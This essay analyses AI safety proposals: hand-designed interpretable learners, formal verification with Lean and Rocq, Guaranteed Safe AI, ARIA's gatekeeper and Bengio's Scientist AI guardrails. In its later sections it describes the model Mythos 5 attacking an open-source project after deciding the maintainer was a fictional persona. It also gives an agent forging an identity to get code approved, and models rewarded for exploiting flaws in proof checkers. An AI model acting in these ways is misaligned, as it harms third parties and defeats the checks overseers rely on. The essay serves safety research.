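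Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that modern AI is grown, not crafted. Johannes Mayer draws the same contrast in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, a short proposal to design the algorithms directly instead of "growing" them with gradient descent. In Mayer's design, the algorithms would stay fixed and only the world model would change, which should make the system easier to reason about. Mayer would then use it for one narrow but decisive task, such as copying a human mind onto a computer.

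Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) describes the ideal as a clean program with careful comments on its starting assumptions and decision rules, but presents this as a guess at what MIRI had in mind. Yudkowsky's early account was less compact. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes, on five levels from code to deliberation. His proposal depended on understanding the parts, but it probably didn't require the program to be short.

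### Diamonds and a computer the size of Jupiter

MIRI tried to find out which ideas were missing by asking what people could not program even with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

If the goal were to get a high score from an indestructible box, a known method would work in principle. The computer would treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and give more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It would then choose the actions with the highest predicted scores. It would never need to examine how a program works, because each one outputs a score.

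The computer gets no score for diamond, so it would have to inspect its model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count the bonds. It would also have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI wrote that nobody had a clear picture of how to build such "inspectable" world models, even by brute force.

Soares compares this with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could carry out the full search, but the idea of searching a tree of moves led to practical programs, including Deep Blue. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because theory supplied only the part of the strongest chess programs that people can understand. AlphaZero also searches a tree of moves, but a trained network evaluates the positions.

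### Compression as a route to readable knowledge

In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (September 2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes building the world model alone, without an agent to act on it. People would search the model for knowledge that could reduce the danger from AI, such as a way to interpret neural networks fully. Ruthenis expects reading the model to be hard but possible, like learning a vast codebase and new physics at the same time.

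The method compresses a large, varied body of data as far as possible, measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. The first thousand even numbers take more than 3,000 digits to write out, but the expression list(range(0, 2000, 2)) takes 23 characters and makes the rule obvious. A neural network that produced the same list would count as a long description, because every weight must be written down. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest description of the world to be a hierarchy of concepts, each simple once the reader knows the ones before it. People seem to organize their own knowledge this way, understanding a body through its organs and an organ through its cells.

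However, the shortest description is not always the clearest. Calling a variable "covalent_bond" instead of "c" adds 12 characters every time it appears, so strict compression would remove the name, along with every comment. Wyeth points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. Ruthenis expects some of this unreadability and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it. The even numbers are easy to read because they follow one rule, whereas a compressed description of the world would contain a huge number of rules that depend on one another.

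The plan was also far from complete when Ruthenis published it. The theory of how to learn a concept from suitable data was well developed, but Ruthenis had no formal account of how to recognise a familiar thing in a new form, and only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into suitable sets. Ruthenis optimistically estimated that finishing it would take three to five years, or much less if AI systems could do the mathematics. AI has become far better at mathematics since then, but someone still has to state the problems precisely.

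One reader objected that a good world model needs an agent, because there is always more to learn and only goals make some facts more worth learning than others. A person could spend a lifetime studying wrinkled shirts. Ruthenis replied that people could direct what the model learns by choosing its data. That seems workable for a model of cell biology, but less so for a general world model.

### Where "tires are usually black" would be stored

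AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the central objection in a reply to Mayer. The programmers either write facts such as "tires are black" into the source code or they don't.

Programmers who write some knowledge in by hand also have to write in millions of other facts. The Cyc project, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, tried to enter common sense by hand and never produced a general AI. Even if it had succeeded, the code would not have been easy to understand, because the world it described is complicated.

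If programmers don't write facts such as "tires are black" into the code, the program has to learn them. Byrnes expects it to end up with a giant store of unlabelled entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36", even if the learning algorithm is short and clear.

Language models already have this division. People wrote the algorithm that trains them, the procedure that runs them and the format in which they store what they learn. Only the contents of the weights are obscure. One commenter on Wyeth's essay points out that the basic rule of gradient descent fits on one line, but this did not make GPT-3 understandable.

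Mayer answers that some formats are much clearer than others. A network can learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, by combining waves of different frequencies, while a line of ordinary Python does the same job and anyone can follow it. Byrnes replies that the line of Python contains no learned numbers, which isn't realistic for a general AI. He suggests comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of five million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. At ten seconds a line, reading the Python once would take about seven years of full-time work. Byrnes accepts that the Python version would be somewhat easier to understand, but not by enough to matter much.

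The objection is right that a readable algorithm does not automatically produce readable knowledge, but people might still be able to label that knowledge later. Researchers have already named what many neurons in ordinary networks respond to, and a consistent format might make labeling easier. They would still have to test every label and could miss a second meaning, as with any interpretability method applied after training.

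### Legg's theorem on a few bits

Wyeth's case that capable learners become complicated draws partly on a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

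The theorem states that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p, and c is a constant that depends on neither n nor p. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. For n = 1,000,000, the shortest such predictor is therefore about a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes.

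The proof constructs a sequence that contradicts the predictor at every step. For example, if the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie, the next bit is always the opposite of its guess.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 10101…, a very simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong forever. A predictor that guesses the opposite of the last bit would learn it easily. But if that predictor starts by guessing 0, its contradicting sequence is 11111…, which the first predictor learns after one mistake. A program that combined the two methods would be longer and would still have a contradicting sequence.

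For any predictor p, a program can generate a sequence that p always predicts wrongly by running p and reversing each guess. The reversing adds only a fixed amount of code, c, so the sequence's complexity is at most p's complexity plus c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, so p's own complexity must be above n − c.

### What the theorem leaves open

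The theorem concerns length, which doesn't determine how easy a program is to understand. Legg's own nearly minimal predictor, for example, is long but easy to explain. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until a certain number of them, h, have produced enough output, and then copies one that matches the sequence so far. Almost all of the predictor's length is in h, the number of those programs that never stop producing bits. No general method can calculate h, so nobody could build the predictor for a large n.

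The theorem also covers sequences that take an extremely long time to generate, and these cause the difficulty. Legg proves that one small predictor can learn every sequence for which some program eventually produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That probably includes most regularities anyone would want an AI to learn. But after seeing 100 bits, this predictor runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for a single guess. Trask's figure for training a current model was 10²⁶. A practical system can't rediscover everything for each guess, so it has to store what it has learned. This seems a better reason than the theorem to expect capable systems to be large.

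Wyeth applies the theorem to trained language models, which can learn new patterns from the text they are given. The training algorithm is fairly simple, but the trained model that does this later learning is highly complicated. The comparison is reasonable, but no language model can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for a language model.

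Legg's paper also shows that any consistent formal system has a limit on n beyond which nobody can prove, for any particular predictor, that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could check every possible proof in turn until it found one, and then output the predictor. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and about 20 bits to state n, so it would be a very short description of the predictor. This is a contradiction, because a predictor that general has no description much shorter than a million bits. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

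This rules out proofs of a very broad kind of ability, but not proofs of narrower safety properties, such as a guarantee that a program never sends data to a certain machine.

### Would a known structure still help?

Mayer accepts that a world model would be hard to interpret because of its size, but argues that people could control it through the structure around it. If they knew how the system stored concepts, they could find the smallest set that a task requires and leave out, say, human psychology. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because an algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street will also learn about people. That knowledge would be useful even to an AI that designs solar cells, which could manipulate someone to get more resources for experiments. Developers could remove people from the training data, but that doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

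Keeping the system's goals in a separate, readable part of the program looks more promising, since people might tolerate an obscure world model if they could be sure of its goals. But the goals have to refer to something in the world model. If the program learned entity 92852384 from photographs of jewellery, "make more of 92852384" might mean diamonds or might include cut glass. MIRI's diamond problem is hard for the same reason. Byrnes adds that the system will face situations unlike any it has learned from, where even a concept that fitted well may generalize in an unwanted way.

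Mayer also suggests limiting how far ahead the system searches. A depth limit has a clear meaning in an explicit tree search, unlike a cap on a neural network's computation. Byrnes answers that nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans appear, and that these plans may be shorter than the intended ones, for example when an agent wants a software project to accept its code.

| Plan | Steps | Allowed at depth 3? |
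|---|---|---|
| find the fault, write a fix, test it, explain it, answer the reviewer | 5 | no |
| create a false identity, use it to approve the code | 2 | yes |

With ten options at each step, lowering the limit from five steps to three cuts the number of full-length plans from 100,000 to 1,000. In this example, the lower limit rules out the honest plan but still allows the fraudulent one.

Byrnes seems right that a limit on search can't replace a way to tell good plans from bad ones, but structure can still prevent particular failures. For example, another commenter on Wyeth's essay argues that nobody could manipulate an AI with suitable bounds on its probabilities by promising it a tiny chance of an enormous reward. The same commenter warns that understanding a system well often just means knowing how it will kill you. Wyeth similarly concludes that a short algorithm that rewrites itself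 into something like noise may be no safer than a complicated one, but that better theory could help people choose what the system optimises.

### The risk of finding the answer

Discovering how intelligence works would also teach people a good deal about how to build it. In his replies to Mayer, Byrnes argues that such a discovery could make a good outcome less likely, even if it helped safety researchers. He compares it to publishing the source code of a misaligned superintelligence, which would open many lines of research but also doom everyone.

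Byrnes expects a well-designed algorithm to need far less computation than today's methods, and thinks a general AI could run on a single consumer graphics card. Many people could then run one, which would make the technology much harder to govern. The algorithm would probably also learn from fewer examples, so less time might pass between mediocre systems and overwhelmingly powerful ones. It might lack some advantages of language models, which rely on human concepts and write out part of their reasoning, although the second advantage is already shrinking.

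Mayer agrees that the discoverers would have to keep the algorithm secret, and ideally not run it until they knew how to steer it. Ruthenis would share the dangerous details only with people who understand the risk. But a reader of Ruthenis's agenda noted that developers quickly turned transformers into agents, and suspected that the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic would once have made similar promises.

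It may be possible to study safety without making the dangerous discovery. Byrnes suggests assuming that the world model uses a familiar format, such as a Bayesian network (which stores beliefs as linked probabilities), and trying to make that safe. Mayer thinks working on intelligence itself produces better ideas, and that there isn't time to finish the safety work first. Byrnes's suggestion seems the better place to start, because if knowing the format helps with safety, a familiar format should be enough to show it.

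Companies have since built very capable agents without any such theory, so keeping one secret would not prevent powerful AI. Who can run powerful AI could still matter a great deal, because a developer can monitor or withdraw its own most capable models, but not a program that runs on anyone's home computer.

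## Scientist AI and Guaranteed Safe AI: safety from explicit models and proofs

A hand-written intelligence would, at best, let people understand the AI itself. Two newer proposals, Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI, have a more modest goal. In both, trained networks would still do much of the thinking, but an explicit structure would sit between the network and the world, so that people could rely on the structure without having to trust the network. Mathematicians and programmers already use AI in roughly this way, and they have learned a good deal about what such a structure can guarantee.

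### Why a proof checker can ignore the prover

Producing the factors 83 and 97 is enough to show that 8,051 is not prime. Anyone can multiply them to check, whether they were found by a year of searching or a lucky guess.

Computer-checked proofs also depend on proofs being easier to check than to find. Leonardo de Moura first developed Lean, a widely used tool for such proofs, at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). The steps of a Lean proof are small enough for a short program, the kernel, to check each one against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

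In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both backed the result with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis holds that there is some c > 0 for which every algorithm needs time 2^(cn), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Leaving out a much smaller factor, the new algorithm needs only

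2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c is, the exponent eventually falls below cn, so the hypothesis is false. People can accept this without knowing how the models found the algorithm, or whether the models had any goal besides reward.

The kernel checks that the steps prove the theorem stated in the file, but not that this theorem is the one people had in mind. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The slower algorithm still refutes the hypothesis, so the difference is harmless. Anthropic kept its formal statement short so that a reader could compare it with the paper, and used AI models to make that comparison.

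Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical kind of computer, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary one. In November, Carlos Toledo, working independently with tools written with Claude, published checks that connect the two measures of time, although some of the steps are still in prose.

The comparison is easier when a trusted statement already exists. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem. Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the theorem, and a program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matched it. Anthropic also reports that the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This is worth checking because a Lean file can add other axioms, including one that assumes the conclusion.

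People also have to trust the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. But Lean itself has had a soundness bug, which can let a false theorem through, and the post recommends extra tests whenever AI wrote the code. This seems wise, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a model for finding flaws in the checker, so checking its proofs may require a more reliable checker than honest mathematicians needed.

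### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Most programs contain bugs that testing has missed. Programmers often look for them by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for a crash. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude turn existing fuzz tests into statements it could prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, as well as bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

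EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs verified by Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, for 239 entry points. An entry point is a small test program that passes its input to part of a library. Each proof shows that, for every input under 64 megabytes, one compiled entry point will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

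The proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes, far more than testing could. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while a computer that tried a million inputs a second for a year would get through about 3 × 10¹³, a number with 14 digits.

The proof holds only if the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V chip and a version of Linux that both behave as the researchers modelled them. It also does not show that the output is right, so an image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could satisfy it. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs too.

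Google DeepMind proved richer properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how one agent wrote specifications under human guidance and other agents wrote the proofs. Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification. Among other things, the proofs establish forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages.

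The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip's instructions that people have to trust. At a minute a line, one person working full time could read the trusted part in about 11 weeks, but would need more than 50 years to read the proofs. This is probably the best current example of a small, understood structure making a large and opaque effort usable.

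Like Anthropic, Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on machine code, so they didn't have to trust the compiler that produces it. Anything left outside a proof can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a program that compresses data. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run.

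### World model, specification, verifier

A chip is an unusually easy environment to describe, because engineers designed it to follow written rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending the same kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
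- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

For an AI that follows a policy π (its rule for choosing actions), the verifier might prove that

P(specification holds | π, world model) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small, stated risk. The AI can remain a black box. Often the simplest method is to leave it alone and prove something about a gate that every proposed action has to pass through.

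Suppose a trained network decides every ten minutes whether to switch on a heater. The specification is that the room must never exceed 25 degrees. In the world model, the room warms by at most 2 degrees in ten minutes with the heater on, and doesn't warm with it off. The designers add a gate that keeps the heater off whenever the room is above 23 degrees.

The proof is short and doesn't require knowing how the network makes its choices. Assume the room is at 25 degrees or below when a step begins. If the heater is on, the room started at 23 or below, so it reaches 25 at most. If the heater is off, the temperature doesn't rise. Either way the room is still at 25 or below when the next step begins, so the same argument applies to that step and every one after it.

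Now suppose the room has a large window, and the midday sun adds 1 degree per step, which the world model leaves out.

| Time | Temperature | Heater | Highest the model allows ten minutes later | Actual temperature ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 22 | on | 24 | 25 |
| 12:10 | 25 | off | 25 | 26 |

By 12:20 the room is above the temperature limit, although the proof contains no mistake and the gate worked perfectly. The proof relied on a model of the room that left out sunlight through the window. Pomerleau's network failed at the bridge for a related reason, but here an engineer can read the two rules about the heater and might notice that neither accounts for the sun.

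If the model included the sun, the verifier would find no proof that the controller keeps the room below 25 degrees. The sun can warm the room even with the heater off, so no way of running the heater can guarantee that limit. This result would be useful because the designers would learn that they need to fit a blind. But they would learn this only if someone thought to include the sun in the model.

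The chance of an omission also limits how much the proof is worth:

chance of a breach ≤ chance of a breach if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

If the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the overall bound on the risk is about 2%. Lowering that bound would take more work on the world model, since even a proof a thousand times stricter would hardly change it.

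Proponents would partly address this by continually comparing the model with reality. At 12:10 the room was at 25 degrees, although the model allowed at most 24. A monitor could have detected this ten minutes before the breach and switched to a backup, such as opening the window. This works when the first sign of error is small and leaves time to react, but it would help less if the first sign were an irreversible accident.

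Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by quality. Near the bottom of their scale is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, and near the top is a model that follows soundly from the laws of physics. A proof based on a black-box simulator would be rigorous, but it would apply to the network's learned version of the world, which might be wrong, so much of the original problem would remain.

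### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, took up the framework in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that helps experts write a mathematical model of an activity and then checks the actions other AI systems propose for that activity. ARIA divided the work into languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce those models and proofs, and trials in areas such as telecommunications, supply chains and medical research.

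When ARIA planned the programme, producing proofs on the necessary scale looked like a major obstacle. The 2026 results have made this much easier. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, and general-purpose models now write millions of lines that pass a checker. Modelling has not obviously become easier to the same degree. A supply chain depends on weather, strikes and customers who change their minds, and none of these is documented the way a chip is.

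Such a programme would therefore add less by building a better prover than by giving engineers a good way to write down what they know about a factory or a network, find what they have missed, and assign a well-calibrated probability to what remains uncertain.

### Scientist AI: a predictor with a veto

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has since proposed a design that gives uncertainty a much larger role. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. One part generates explanations of the available data, and another answers questions by combining what the explanations imply.

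The system is meant to keep many explanations at once and weight each by how probable it is. For an explanation θ and data D, the weight follows Bayes' rule:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

An explanation gains weight if it makes the data likely, and P(θ) gives simpler explanations a head start. Developers could then use the system as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent takes an action a, the guardrail estimates

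P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, θ) × P(θ | D)

where the sum runs over the explanations, and it blocks the action if the total is above a threshold that people have set.

Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project in July 2026 gives a way to see what this might change. The model told itself that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Suppose a guardrail considered the same action, with a threshold of 1% and the following invented numbers:

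| Explanation | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project is part of the exercise | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| The maintainer is a real person | 10% | 80% | 8% |

The total is 8%, so the guardrail blocks the action, even though it and the agent rank the same explanation as more likely. An agent that uses only the explanation it ranks most likely predicts no harm. The guardrail would allow the action only if it put the chance of a real maintainer below 1.25%.

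When a Scientist AI reads a sentence, it should record only that somebody wrote it, and then look for an explanation of why they did. A language model, by contrast, learns to continue text whether or not the text is true. Mythos 5's notes called the maintainer a "persona", and later stages of its work seem to have taken this as settled. A Scientist AI would have treated the word as evidence about the author of the notes, who might have been wrong.

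### What the designers build in and what the network learns

The designers of a Scientist AI build in the rule for weighing explanations, the distinction between a claim and the fact that someone made it, the threshold, and the restriction to answering questions. There are far too many explanations for the designers to write out, so a neural network has to learn to propose them and to estimate the probabilities. That network could be as large and as hard to interpret as any language model.

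The guardrail can therefore fail even with a correct formula if the network's estimate is wrong. If the network had learned to make the same faulty inferences as Mythos 5, it might have estimated the chance of a real maintainer at 1%. The total would then be 0.8%, and the guardrail would allow the attack.

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect more accurate probabilities. They would train the predictor to match the probabilities that follow from the data, without rewarding it for what happens in the world afterwards, so it would have no incentive to conclude that the maintainer was fake. They also expect more computation to make the estimates more accurate, so the system would become safer as it grew. More computation may just help an agent with a slightly wrong goal find better ways to exploit the error.

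The first reason seems strong, since it removes the pressure that AISI's researchers suspected of encouraging Mythos 5's reasoning. The second is more doubtful because it describes what happens as training approaches an ideal, and real training stops well short of that. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores, for example, were little help once researchers altered the binding site. A guardrail's most important decisions will come in situations nobody has seen before, where its probabilities are hardest to check.

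A stricter rule gives some protection. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derive limits on the risk from the still-plausible explanation that makes an action look worst. If an explanation with a 1% probability counts as plausible, the guardrail uses that explanation's 80% chance of harm and blocks the attack despite the bad estimate. But it also blocks many harmless actions, because almost anything looks dangerous under some unlikely explanation. The mathematical guarantee requires the true explanation to be among those considered and to have a high enough initial probability.

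The researchers tested these rules on a small gambling game in which some choices could cause an "explosion". In a game that small, a computer can list the explanations and calculate their probabilities. For an agent on the open internet, it can only approximate those probabilities, so a convincing test of Scientist AI would have to measure how good the approximation is.

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding. The plan was to show that the method works on openly available models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version on the scale of the leading systems. Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail needs to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. A successful small demonstration therefore could not by itself show that the method would restrain the most capable agents.

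### Saying what counts as harm

Both proposals need a definition of harm, and even simple requirements are hard to state. A controller that never switches the heater on satisfies the 25-degree limit but leaves the people in the room freezing. Adding a minimum temperature would fix that, but the requirements might still omit humidity, fumes or the cost of fuel.

Programmers struggle to write correct specifications even for far simpler tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. Some of the disputes were between two defensible readings of the same problem, so not all 80 are clear errors. But if specialists have this much trouble specifying short exercises, a formula for harm to society is unlikely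 to be correct at the first attempt.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a software verification company, describe the same shift in *The proof is in the spec*. As proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They still consider AI-written formal models an excellent way to find bugs, because writing one forces both people and AI to reason explicitly about what a program is supposed to do.

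Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that a specification need not capture everything people value. For example, a rule that a power line never carries more than its rated load is useful on its own. This is a good reply for an AI with a narrow job, but it is less convincing for a general agent, which can cause harm in ways the specification's writers didn't anticipate.

With Scientist AI, people could instead describe harm in ordinary language, and the system would keep several interpretations open, just as it keeps several explanations of the data. If an action is harmful under any reasonable interpretation, the guardrail can block it. This covers far more situations than a formula would, but the meaning of "harm" is then encoded in the trained network, and nobody can prove much about it. The two proposals seem to trade coverage against certainty, and so far no one has found a way to have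 both.

### People and cells in the world model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that anyone will obtain strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease or mass manipulation, involve systems too complex to model well enough for a proof. A proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a reliable model of the human body, and even AlphaFold 3 often misjudges whether a molecule will still bind to a single protein after that protein is altered.

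The usual answer is that a safety proof needs only a bound. The heater's world model couldn't predict the temperature at 12:10, but it put an upper limit on the temperature, and without the window that was enough. Engineers routinely rely on such bounds, as when they design a bridge for the heaviest traffic it could carry without forecasting the traffic.

Bounds work badly for people, though. A justified bound on what someone might do after reading a persuasive message has to allow almost any action. With that bound in the world model, the verifier could approve little besides an AI that sends no messages. Similarly, a justified bound on a molecule's effects often includes "may be toxic", so the verifier would have to refuse approval.

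A gate that blocks any action it can't assess may still be a reasonable design. The AI would act freely where good models exist, such as in software or parts of the electricity grid, and would need human approval elsewhere. Dickson's argument is a strong objection to a guarantee for a general-purpose agent, but a much weaker one to this design. However, humans would still have to make decisions without a proof in medicine, politics and dealings with other people, where a mistake could do the most harm.

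### Turning the predictor into an agent

A system that only answers questions can become part of one that acts. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carries out the best one, and repeats. The combined system would pursue that goal even though the predictor has no goals, and better predictions would make it more effective.

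Bengio and colleagues accept that people could do this. They answer that the same predictor can estimate the harm from each action, so a careful developer could build an agent with a strong veto inside it. A careless or malicious developer could delete the veto, so their answer also relies on security around the system and laws about its use. The secret algorithm that Mayer hoped to discover would need much the same protections. The design protects against an AI that develops its own aims by accident, but not against an owner with bad aims.

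Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Training that scored the system on such cases would favour self-fulfilling predictions, and making those is uncomfortably close to acting on the world. One remedy is to train the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. This removes the incentive but makes the forecast less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen once it is published.

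### Keeping up with faster rivals

Companies can already sell agents that work without proofs or vetoes, so a safer method that takes years longer to develop may arrive too late to matter. Proponents answer that their methods don't have to outperform those agents, because a company can keep its capable model and put a guardrail or a verified gate in front of it.

The reply is stronger for proofs than for Scientist AI. In 2026, Anthropic and DeepMind used the kind of opaque model that worries the proponents to produce guarantees that would once have taken experts years, so progress in black-box AI speeds up this part of the safety work too. A Scientist AI guardrail as intelligent as the agent it monitors is much more expensive, because someone has to train a second frontier system and run it before every risky action.

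Guardrails also cause delays and false alarms. If a guardrail blocks 1% of harmless actions and a task takes 200 actions, about 87% of runs with only harmless actions will be blocked at least once. A bank or a hospital might accept that, but a company racing to sell a programming assistant probably wouldn't unless its customers or the law required it to.
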